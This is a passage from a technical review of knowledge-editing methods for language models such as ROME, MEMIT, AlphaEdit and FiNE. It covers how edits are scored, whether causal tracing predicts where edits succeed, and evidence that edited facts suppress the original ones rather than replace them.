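Liu and colleagues show that giving the new pairs unlimited weight restores ROME's exact constraint. Giving the old pairs unlimited weight instead gives AlphaEdit, a newer variant that changes W only in directions the old keys do not use.

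MEMIT also divides the work between adjacent layers. For layers 4 to 8, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the change to the residual stream that is needed after layer 8, at the subject's last token.
2. Edit layer 4 to supply one fifth of it.
3. Run the model again, measure what is still missing after layer 8, and edit layer 5 to supply a quarter of that.
4. Continue with a third at layer 6, half at layer 7 and the remainder at layer 8.

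MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, and each layer ends up with a roughly equal share of the change, regardless of how much it contributed to recalling the old fact. MEMIT does not trace the separate contributions to "Italy" and change each one.

### How researchers score an edit

An edit should change the fact in any wording and leave other facts alone. Hase and colleagues use three scores, each of which is 1 for a perfect edit. If p is the probability of the new object before the edit and p′ the probability afterwards, then:

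- rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p), on the prompt used for the edit
- paraphrase score = the same formula, on other wordings that keep the subject's name
- neighbourhood score = 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|), on prompts about similar subjects with the same relation and the same true object

An edit that raises "France" from 2% to 95% for the Colosseum has a rewrite score of 0.95. If it also raises "France" from 10% to 30% for the Trevi Fountain, the neighbourhood score is 0.78, because the probability moved by 20 points out of a possible 90.

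Other papers call similar measures efficacy, generalisation and specificity, but often calculate them differently. Verma and colleagues count an edit as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. An edit that raises "France" from 2% to 30% while "Italy" falls to 25% would be a complete success on that measure but have a rewrite score of only 0.29.

### Tracing effects and edit success in GPT-J

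Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing result for a particular fact predicts where that fact is easiest to edit. They tested GPT-J, a 28-layer model, on 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some peaks were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

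For each fact, the researchers restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and measured the fraction of the lost probability this recovered. They then used ROME to insert a false object at layer 6 and, in separate runs, at eight other layers from 1 to 28.

Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were very slightly harder to change there, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and rewrite score. They should have been easier to change if tracing showed where to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

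The researchers also calculated R², the share of the variation in rewrite scores that a predictor accounts for. R² was 0.947 for the choice of layer alone, 0.016 for the tracing effect alone, and 0.948 for both together. Knowing where tracing had located a fact therefore explained 0.1 percentage points more of the variation than the layer alone.

The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, windows of ten layers, or tracing effects at the subject's last token only. The effects of setting MLP outputs to zero predicted edit success no better than the effects of restoring them.

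Hase and colleagues tested whether the result arises because GPT-J spreads most facts so widely that every layer holds a part. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The tracing effect added 0.2 percentage points for these facts, which counts against that explanation, at least as far as tracing can identify concentrated facts.

### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

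Causal tracing restores a true answer after noise has hidden the subject, while an ordinary edit inserts a false answer about a clearly named subject. Hase and colleagues designed four more editing problems to narrow this difference. They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of either one MLP layer or five. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and shows the largest increase in R² from tracing across the four methods.

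| Editing problem | What the edit trains the model to do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

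Fact Forcing uses the same noised input as causal tracing and has the same aim, so it is the editing task most likely to show a connection between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works. The largest gain came from fine-tuning five layers, the same number that the researchers restored in tracing. With ROME, the gain was only 0.003. Even in Fact Forcing, an editor would have done better to choose one good layer for all facts than to follow the tracing result for each.

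Tracing added almost nothing for Fact Erasure, which is more surprising because deleting a fact would seem to depend more on its location than overwriting it does.

### Did the scores leave anything to explain?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, no measure of location can distinguish good layers from bad ones, which is a serious weakness in the main comparison.

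It also affects the R² of 0.947 for the choice of layer. The published errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 for the rewrite scores. If one layer in eight always scored 0 and the others always scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.33, and with one layer in nine it would be 0.31. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from edits failing at the last layer.

That failure is architectural. ROME writes to the subject's last token, and no attention remains after the last layer to carry the edit to the end of the prompt. The 0.947 is therefore weak evidence that editors need to choose carefully among the other layers.

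Paraphrase scores are a better test because they vary more. For ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 27.9% of their variation, the tracing effect alone explained 0.1%, and the two together explained 30.3%. Across all the editing problems and methods, adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer increased the explained variation by less than 3 percentage points for paraphrase scores and at most 2 for neighbourhood scores.

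Some of the unexplained variation in paraphrase scores may be noise that no predictor could account for, since the paraphrases begin with unrelated text. But the average of the three scores had a slightly negative relationship with tracing at most layers, which noise alone would not produce. Near-perfect rewrite scores exaggerate the contrast between 0.947 and 0.016, but they do not explain why tracing failed to predict the other outcomes.

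The best layer to edit also depends on what an editor wants to protect. Hase and colleagues measured damage to the model's general description of the subject. They had the unedited model continue "[subject] is a" and checked how unlikely those continuations became after the edit. Editing later layers generally did less damage by this measure, while editing earlier layers tended to do better on the other scores.

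### Why edits work away from the traced layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers supply. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Such an override is plausible because gradient descent keeps adjusting v* until the new object outweighs whatever the rest of the model adds.

Edits at layer 25 of GPT-J fit this explanation well. Only three attention layers remain after that point, so the edits cannot change what earlier heads have already copied from the subject. They still scored above 96% on the original prompt, so they must have worked by sending a strong new signal through the last few layers, whether or not the earlier heads were still contributing the old answer.

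The researchers note a problem with their own suggestion. Swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it, which implies that each layer depends on receiving the right information from those before it. Yet editing in a new value works at almost any layer. This may be partly because the search for v* runs through the model's actual later layers, and so finds a vector that works with them.

Hochman and colleagues' work on minimal paths suggests another explanation. If several layers must process a name in turn, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them. Causal tracing could miss such a layer, because restoring it alone does not bring the answer back while the others are still damaged.

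This explanation fits early layers better than late ones, since the primary paths usually ended early in the model. But putting the wrong name into late vectors at the subject's position nearly always changed the answer, so those vectors can influence it even if their layers did not retrieve the fact. These results come from newer models. Testing the explanation directly would require finding minimal paths and making edits for the same facts in the same model.

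Hase and colleagues conclude more broadly that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows which internal vectors carry information that can restore an answer, whereas editing shows which weights can be changed to produce a new one. Finding the vectors that restore an answer therefore does not show that weights elsewhere in the model would be a bad place to edit.

This account seems incomplete, because the connection stayed weak in Fact Forcing even though the input and the aim matched those of tracing. Either way, the results weaken one of the two main arguments for the older view, namely that ROME succeeded by editing the region that tracing had picked out.

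Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### Choosing neurons instead of layers

Causal tracing might fail to guide edits because whole layers are too coarse a unit. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, tested a finer method called FiNE. It scores every neuron at the last token of the prompt by

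score = a(w·u)

where a is the neuron's activation, w is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and u is the vocabulary vector for the old object. This is direct logit attribution for a single neuron, without the final rescaling. FiNE selects the highest-scoring neurons from all but the last few layers, about 20 per fact, and learns an addition to each one's w that makes the model give the new object.

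To test whether the choice of neurons matters, the researchers replaced them with random ones and kept the rest of the method. They measured how often the edit succeeded, how often it carried over to another name for the subject, and how often other facts about the subject stayed the same.

| Measure | Model | Chosen neurons | Random neurons | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit succeeds | GPT-J | 99.8% | 85.6% | 99.2% |
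| | LLaMA-2 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Works for another name | GPT-J | 90.6% | 60.8% | 74.1% |
| | LLaMA-2 | 89.8% | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 89.6% | 79.0% | 74.6% |
| Other facts about the subject unchanged | GPT-J | 84.2% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| | LLaMA-2 | 92.6% | 89.4% | 49.1% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 90.5% | 84.1% | 41.9% |

The best evidence here that localisation helps is how well edits carry over to another name. Editing chosen neurons rather than random ones raised this score by 11 to 30 percentage points in all three models. In LLaMA-3, every edit to random neurons also succeeded on the original prompt, which again shows that success on that prompt reveals little about location.

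Most of FiNE's advantage in protecting other facts must come from something else, because editing random neurons protected them nearly as well. FiNE changes about 97,000 weights in LLaMA-2, while ROME changes 45 million. It also selects neurons by their activity at the end of the prompt instead of at the subject's name. Either difference could explain why FiNE does less damage to other facts about the subject.

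Removing the localisation step from ROME had a smaller effect. Edits succeeded 2 to 3 points less often and carried over to other names 2 to 6 points less often. Other facts about the subject survived 12 to 14 points more often, but the model's text became more repetitive.

Pan and colleagues also restricted FiNE to one layer of LLaMA-2 at a time. Edits succeeded at least 99% of the time at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The score for other names rose from 73.7% at layer 5 to 87.3% at layer 20, and reached 89.8% when FiNE could select neurons from several layers. Edits at layer 25 best preserved other facts about the subject, leaving 95.4% unchanged. Using FiNE's neuron scores to choose the location therefore worked well overall but was not best on every measure.

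These tests rarely check whether an edit also changes facts about other subjects. To change an actress's citizenship from India, FiNE selected a GPT-J neuron whose top words included "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai". Such a neuron probably contributes to answers about many Indian people. But in the set of facts used for the table, only 0.9% of the prompts for checking side effects changed the subject, so the results provide little evidence about whether other people kept their citizenship. The neighbourhood score of Hase and colleagues changes the subject but not the relation, so it does not measure side effects on other relations.

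### Layer averages in masked diffusion models

Tracing and editing match more closely in masked diffusion models, which start with an answer made of blanks and fill them in over several steps rather than writing from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream.

One experiment compared the success rate of edits at each position in the model with the average tracing effect there. Each edit changed four adjacent layers, and this window moved through the model one layer at a time. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, edits still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had declined.

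The low figure for Dream does not seem to come from a flaw in causal tracing. Two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one on setting MLP outputs to zero, each correlated at 0.98 with tracing in that model.

The 0.98 correlation for LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages for layers, and the two sets of averages come from different facts. For example, if edits succeed 95% of the time at layer 5 and 50% at layer 20, and the tracing effect is also stronger on average at layer 5, then both averages are higher at layer 5. But among the edits at layer 5, facts with a strong tracing effect may be no easier to change than facts with a weak one. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, which smooths both curves and makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

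Tracing might therefore suggest a reasonable region to try in a new model, but not which layer suits a particular fact. Even as a rough guide, it can point to the wrong token. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at its last token.

Weak localisation also did not make facts much harder to edit. At similar levels of confidence, LLaDA's strongest tracing effects were 18% to 57% as large as those of LLaMA-3-8B. Park and Jo take this to mean that recall is more spread out in LLaDA. Yet edits to single-token answers succeeded 92% of the time in LLaDA and 98% in LLaMA.

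The gap between the two models was much wider when the new answer had four tokens, with a success rate of 27% for LLaDA and 89% for the other model. LLaDA did worse because the search for the target value had used only a completely blank answer, while LLaDA also has to continue from partly filled ones. Including partly filled answers in the search raised its success rate to 73% with the same layers, so the choice of layers was not the cause. More optimisation steps without those answers raised it only to 39%.

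### Where current methods edit

Most editors still use layers chosen in earlier work. Liu and colleagues follow previous practice and edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL, and 4 to 8 of Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. Citing Meng and colleagues, they explain that early MLP layers begin retrieving a fact. This is the original argument from average tracing effects, which does not imply that each fact has its own best layer.

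Other researchers edit similar models elsewhere. The three models in this table all belong to the Llama 3 family and have about 8 billion parameters each.

| Researchers | Layers edited with MEMIT | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Jo | 1 to 4 | Best results when they tried every window of four layers |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 to 8 | Earlier practice |
| Verma and colleagues | 16 to 20 | Region where English edits came closest to those needed in other languages |

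Verma and colleagues state that the layer a method edits need not be the layer that stores the fact. They also measured how much choosing a layer for each fact could help. For 82 facts, they compared the change made by an English edit with the change that an edit in a second language would have needed, and picked the layer where the two differed least in direction. The best layer varied widely between facts. Choosing it reduced the mismatch by 0.09 to 0.14, but 0.77 to 0.80 remained, measured relative to the size of the English change. Choosing the layer this way also required information from the second language, which an editor working only in English would not have.

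Settings that work in one family of models may fail in another for reasons unrelated to where facts are located. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits in each of several models. The new object became more probable than the old one in over 99% of cases in Llama3-8B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Qwen2.5-3B, but in only 49% in Phi-3 and 45% in Gemma-2. They suspect that edits fail more often in Gemma-2 because it rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. AlphaEdit is designed on the assumption that a change to W reaches the stream unaltered, so the rescaling could distort an edit at any layer.

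Park and Jo choose which layers to edit by testing each group of layers on 500 facts, rather than relying on tracing, and keep the group that does best on the original prompts and their paraphrases. They ignore specificity when choosing because the layers where edits disturb other facts least also tend to be those where the edit fails.

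## Does an edit replace the fact or suppress it?

After a successful edit, the model answers "France" when asked which country the Colosseum is in. This answer doesn't show whether the edit removed "Italy" or added enough support for "France" to outscore it. If recall is additive, other parts of the model probably still support "Italy", but "France" scores higher.

Suppose components that respond to the word "country" add 4 to the scores of both "Italy" and "France", and those that respond to the subject add 3 to the score of "Italy". An edit could change the answer to "France" by adding 8 to its score, which outweighs the original fact, or by moving the subject's 3 points from "Italy" to "France", which replaces it.

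| | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 7 | 4 |
| After an edit that outweighs the fact | 7 | 12 |
| After an edit that replaces the fact | 4 | 7 |

Both edits put "France" first, but they give different results if something weakens the new signal. If the signal drops to a quarter of its strength, the outweighing edit adds only 2, so "Italy" wins 7 to 6. With the replacing edit, "France" still leads 4.75 to 4.

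ROME could also lower the score of "Italy" directly, since it searches for any value vector that makes "France" more probable. Weakening the signal would bring "Italy" back in that case too, so the return of an old answer doesn't show whether the edit had outweighed that answer or suppressed it.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that every edit depends on. They edited facts from CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) and Qwen2.5 (7B). They then trained a mask that either keeps each weight in the edited matrix or sets it to zero. A single mask had to work for all the edits made with one method in one model.

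For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others with the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once and trained the mask on only the last of the five edited layers. They tested it on a model with 1,000 different edits. Training minimised

L = β × KL + max(0, s − 0.1) + max(0, 3 − ln[P(old) / P(new)])

KL measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from those of the unedited model, β sets the weight of that term, and s is the fraction of weights set to zero. The last term becomes zero once the old object is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

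The edits worked well before masking, with the old object still more probable than the new one in at most 1.7% of ROME edits and 7.2% of MEMIT edits. The table shows how the masks affected edits outside the training set.

| Method | Model | Weights set to zero | Old object more probable than new | Same top answer as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
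| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 for ten relations absent from training. If the masks had only learned to favour common answers to the training relations, they should have reversed fewer of these edits. Holmov and colleagues conclude that different edits rely on the same small set of weights, and that the original facts remain in the model.

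Their main score counts an edit as reversed if the old object is more probable than the new one, even if neither is the model's answer. Even complete recovery might score below 100%. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that, on a similar set of facts, the unedited GPT-J gave the true object a higher probability than the false one in only about 79% of cases. But a model can also favor the old object without knowing the fact, for example by guessing a person's language from their name.

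Matching the unedited model's top answer is a stricter test, and the masks passed it in 60% to 78% of cases. Some of those matches may be on a generic word, since the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true object an average probability of only 0.045.

### Could the old answer come from the edited layer?

Recovering the old answer does not prove that other layers had kept it. ROME adds a rank-one change to the original matrix, so subtracting that change restores the original model exactly, even if no other layer stored anything about the fact. The mask leaves 85% to 95% of the edited matrix in place, so the old answer could come from what remains of the original weights there.

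In other experiments, Holmov and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in the ROME-edited matrix without training a mask. Removing about 40% of the weights in GPT-2 XL, or 50% in LLaMA-3.2, made the old object more probable than the new one in roughly 90% of cases. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest 40% account for about 87% of the sum of their squares. Removing that much leaves very little of the layer's normal function, so the preference for the old object probably came from other parts of the model.

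The MEMIT results support the same conclusion. The mask covers only the last of the five edited layers and leaves the other four changed. If each layer supplies about a fifth of the edit, cancelling the last layer's share would leave most of the new signal. Yet the mask reversed 70% to 78% of unseen edits, so it must do more than restore one layer to its earlier state.

The positions of the zeroed weights also suggest that the mask does not simply undo the edit. Only 18% of the zeroed weights were among those ROME had changed most. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's change had a size of 18.47 over the whole matrix but only 1.85 at the masked positions. If these figures are norms, an evenly spread change would have a norm of about 5.8 over a tenth of the positions. The mask was concentrated in a few output dimensions, and it removed 74.6% of the weights in the most affected one.

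The most direct evidence that an edit leaves support for the old answer in place comes from GPT-2 XL. The layers edited with MEMIT raised the old answer's score more than they had before the edit, so the edit evidently did not work by removing that support. Together, these results favour the additive prediction, though they do not show how much each unedited layer contributes to the old answer's score.

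### Do later layers attend too strongly to the edit?

ROME makes a model assign new facts a much higher probability than it gave the old ones. In GPT-2 XL, the unedited model gave original answers an average probability of 0.045, while the edited model gave new answers 0.87 after ROME and 0.61 after MEMIT. The corresponding figures for ROME in LLaMA-3.2 were 0.00002 and 0.0002, too low for the new answer to be the one the model usually gives. The LLaMA-3.2 measurement may have used the wrong token, so the GPT-2 XL figures are more informative.

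Holmov and colleagues traced how the signal spreads by using the logit lens to measure each layer's contribution to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution rose from 0.13 to 4.55. Later attention layers also contributed much more than before. In LLaMA-3.2, attention's contribution rose later, in layers 19 to 21. The contributions of later MLP layers followed broadly similar curves for old and new facts. Applying the mask removed the attention spikes and changed the MLP contributions much less.

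Holmov and colleagues call this overattention. On their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it disproportionately, which prevents the old fact from reaching the output.

An attention layer can contribute more to the answer after an edit without its heads attending more to the subject. If the edit makes the vector at the subject five times as large, a head that copies that vector adds five times as much to the answer, even though its attention is unchanged.

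Wang and colleagues found that after an edit, some heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-J attend much more to the subject's last token. They call this attention drift. They then changed ROME's search for a value vector to penalize any head that gave the subject more attention than the maximum any head in that layer had given it before the edit.

Penalizing this extra attention barely changed the share of successful edits, which went from 99.88% to 99.76%. For other wordings, the share fell from 99.58% to 96.36%. Many edits should have failed if they depended on the extra attention, so it seems to be largely a side effect. A strong signal that heads copy with ordinary attention would be enough for an edit to succeed, and that is closer to a simple sum.

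Holmov and colleagues also support their account with a test in which they kept the mask in place while ROME made its edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to mean that ROME cannot get around the blocked weights.

A simpler possibility is that zeroing most of the weights in some output dimensions stops the layer from producing the intended value, because ROME calculates its change on the assumption that the layer will use the whole matrix. This could happen even if another change to the same layer would have worked. Repeating the test with an equally large random mask would help distinguish these explanations.

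### New answers to the wrong questions

An edit that adds a large score for "Rome" can also affect questions unrelated to location. *But is it really in Rome?* (Thibodeau, 2022) describes an example from a hackathon project in which a model was edited to place the Louvre in Rome. The edited model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

Wang and colleagues used 1,683 facts to measure how common such intrusions are. In one test, they asked about a different property of the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower after an edit had moved it to New York. GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited object in 79.7% of cases before editing, but in only 11.9% after a ROME edit. In Llama3-8B, the rate fell from 92.7% to 29.4%. The edited object's average probability in GPT-J after the edit was 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the true answer.

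The edit had little effect on questions about another subject if the prompt did not mention the edited subject. GPT-J's preference for the true answer fell only from 82.4% to 80.3%. When the prompt began with the edited statement, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in", it fell from 62.0% to 30.4%. The usual neighbourhood test leaves the edited subject out of the prompt, so it misses most of the damage.

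Additive recall offers a simple explanation. Even before an edit, the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues identified add some support for irrelevant facts about the subject, and an edit can make that support much larger. If the word "colour" adds 4 to the score of every colour and the edit adds 8 to the score of "New York", the model will answer "New York" when asked what colour the Eiffel Tower is.

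Attention drift makes this worse. When Wang and colleagues put the unedited model's attention weights back into ten adjacent layers, the probability of the edited object fell by 54% in one kind of test and 90% in the other. Their penalty on extra attention raised GPT-J's score on questions about other properties from 11.9% to 27.8%, still far below the original 79.7%. The remaining gap is consistent with heads with ordinary attention also copying the strengthened signal.

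### Prompts that bring the old answer back

If the old fact still has support, a prompt that weakens the new signal or strengthens the old one should reverse some edits. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one after a suitable opening. They tried three kinds of opening:

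- a short Wikipedia summary of the old object
- the old object's name, repeated several times
- a question about the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer after each opening, for facts from CounterFact.

| Editing method | Summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
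| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

The researchers kept only prompts that reversed an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method called MEND, so these rates don't measure how often edits fail in general. AlphaEdit was not used to select the prompts, so its high rates show that the weakness extends beyond the methods used to find them.

The openings also name or describe the old object, so the experiment does not separate recall from copying. A model that says "Joe Biden" after reading his name several times may be copying from the prompt, and repeating a different name might overturn an unedited fact just as easily.

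Xie and colleagues found that some attention heads in later layers strongly promoted the old answer at the end of the prompt. Zeroing these heads in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. In the other models and with MEMIT, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points. In every case, the old answer remained more probable than the new one on average, so other components must also have supported it.

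The heads could have recalled the old answer from the subject or copied it from the opening text. At the subject's last token, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the earlier layers. Xie and colleagues infer that little of the old fact had accumulated there, which would point to copying from the text. But a low rank does not rule out recall, because Geva and colleagues found that attention could extract an answer that ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector.

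The openings also weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, probably because preceding text changes the layer's neuron activations, so the key matches the edit less closely and the layer outputs less of the new value. ROME averages the key over many random openings to prevent this, but those openings are not about the old object. This part of the result fits the invented sum, where a weaker edit is enough to bring "Italy" back.

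### Edits are easier to lose than learned facts

Further training can test this without putting the old answer in the prompt. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material, including web text and film reviews. They also tracked 100 facts the model had learned in its original training.

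Edited facts were generally less likely than unedited ones to survive fine-tuning. Editing lowered recall of the unedited facts from 100% to about 80%, but fine-tuning caused almost no further loss. How many edits survived depended heavily on the editing method and the fine-tuning data. ROME edits survived best when that data had the same format as CounterFact.

Wen and Zhang tested where edits were vulnerable by making them at layer 10 and then fine-tuning only five adjacent layers at a time. Edits survived least often when the five layers were centred on layer 10. When they trained only layers after the 40th, edits survived as well as the other facts did. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning only the edited layers removes more edits than fine-tuning every layer.

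An edit therefore depends heavily on one part of the model. Recall of the other facts stayed about the same whichever five layers changed, as redundancy would predict. But the model also recalled those facts when every layer changed, so the experiment shows that they are durable, not how they are distributed. Wen and Zhang also chose facts that the model knew with high confidence, which may make them unusually hard to lose.

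### Why related answers stay the same

Thibodeau found that an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome affected prompts that named the tower, but not prompts that named only the city. The edited model wrote about the Colosseum when asked about a famous tower in Rome, and it still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris when asked about Paris. He also changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux to English, but the model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her through one of her films. These are individual examples, mostly from GPT-2, so they don't show how common such failures are.

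The design of the edit explains much of this. ROME ties the new value to the key for the subject's last token, and a prompt that doesn't name the subject may not produce a similar key. One edit to "cheese" did not affect the French word "fromage", but it did affect some names of cheeses, such as cheddar.

An edit may also leave related facts unchanged. If ROME's search rewards only the answer "France" for the Colosseum, nothing in the calculation requires the model to change the city from Rome to Paris, or to change the language that visitors will hear outside. A person who learned that the building was in France would update those answers too.

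An edit may fail on two-step questions because the model identifies the subject too late. Suppose someone edits layer 5 to change the capital of Italy, then asks for the capital of the country that contains the Colosseum. The prompt does not contain "Italy", so the model has to work out the country first. If it does so in layer 12, the vector has already passed the edited weights, and the edit does not affect the answer. The model may also use different components for such questions, since Elhelo and colleagues found separate sets for direct and two-step tasks.

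Holmov and colleagues offer another explanation for why edits fail to propagate, that the edit only hides the old fact and the model continues to use it elsewhere. That may contribute, but edits would often fail to propagate even if they erased the old fact completely. Removing the link from the Colosseum to Italy would not create a link from France to the Colosseum, or determine which French city the model should name. The failure to propagate is therefore weak evidence that the old fact survives.

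### A model with an addressable memory

If these failures come from the way transformers store facts, a model that can read a shared store more than once should do better. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) tested this with small models trained on invented facts about 2,000 entities. The models also learned to answer two-step questions, such as where a person's employer is based.

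Niu compared four designs, each with the equivalent of 12 layers. One is an ordinary transformer, which uses each layer once, and another is a looped transformer, which runs the same three layers four times. The other two designs each add a shared memory to one of these, which the model uses at three points while processing a question. The memory has 128 small MLPs, and a router selects which of them to use for each vector.

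The edit changed the first step of a two-step question, for example by moving a person from one company to another. Niu counted the edit as propagating only if the model then gave the new company's location. The test included only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit and edits that had changed the direct answer. The table gives the results for five training runs of each design.

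| Design | Average share of edits that propagated | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 0% to 3.3% |
| Looped | 12.9% | 3.9% to 29.7% |
| Ordinary with memory | 81.0% | 71.3% to 95.5% |
| Looped with memory | 86.3% | 77.8% to 91.9% |

Every run with memory did better than every run without it. Failed edits do not explain the difference, because direct edits always succeeded in both designs without memory.

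The ordinary transformer is a poor comparison, however, because it never learned to combine facts in two-step questions unlike those in its training set. It had probably memorised the answers it got right, so there was no first step for an edit to change. The looped transformer did learn to combine facts, which makes its 12.9% more informative. But Niu searched for the location of the facts less thoroughly in this model than in the models with memory, and editing different weights might have produced more propagation.

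Niu checked whether one part of the memory controlled each fact in the looped model. For every fact tested, the same small MLP dominated when the model answered a direct question and when it used the fact as the second step of a longer question. Suppressing that MLP lowered recall to 17% on average, while suppressing a different one had no effect. The model could still recall 33% of the facts with the memory switched off entirely, so the memory was not the only store.

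Propagation also did not require a separate location for every fact. With 13 MLPs instead of 128, each held about 3,000 facts, and 78% of edits still propagated in the looped model. Using 128 MLPs mainly helped protect other facts. Even then, an edit often changed other facts in the same MLP, from about 5% of the least similar to 50% of the most similar. It changed only about 0.1% of randomly chosen unrelated facts.

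These results suggest that models trained on ordinary language lack a store of facts that later steps can reuse, though Niu does not claim that the results extend to such models. In a standard transformer, each MLP layer has its own weights and processes a given position only once, so a later step cannot go back to the layer that an editor changed. In the models with memory, the second step reads from the same store as the first, so a corrected fact is available to both.
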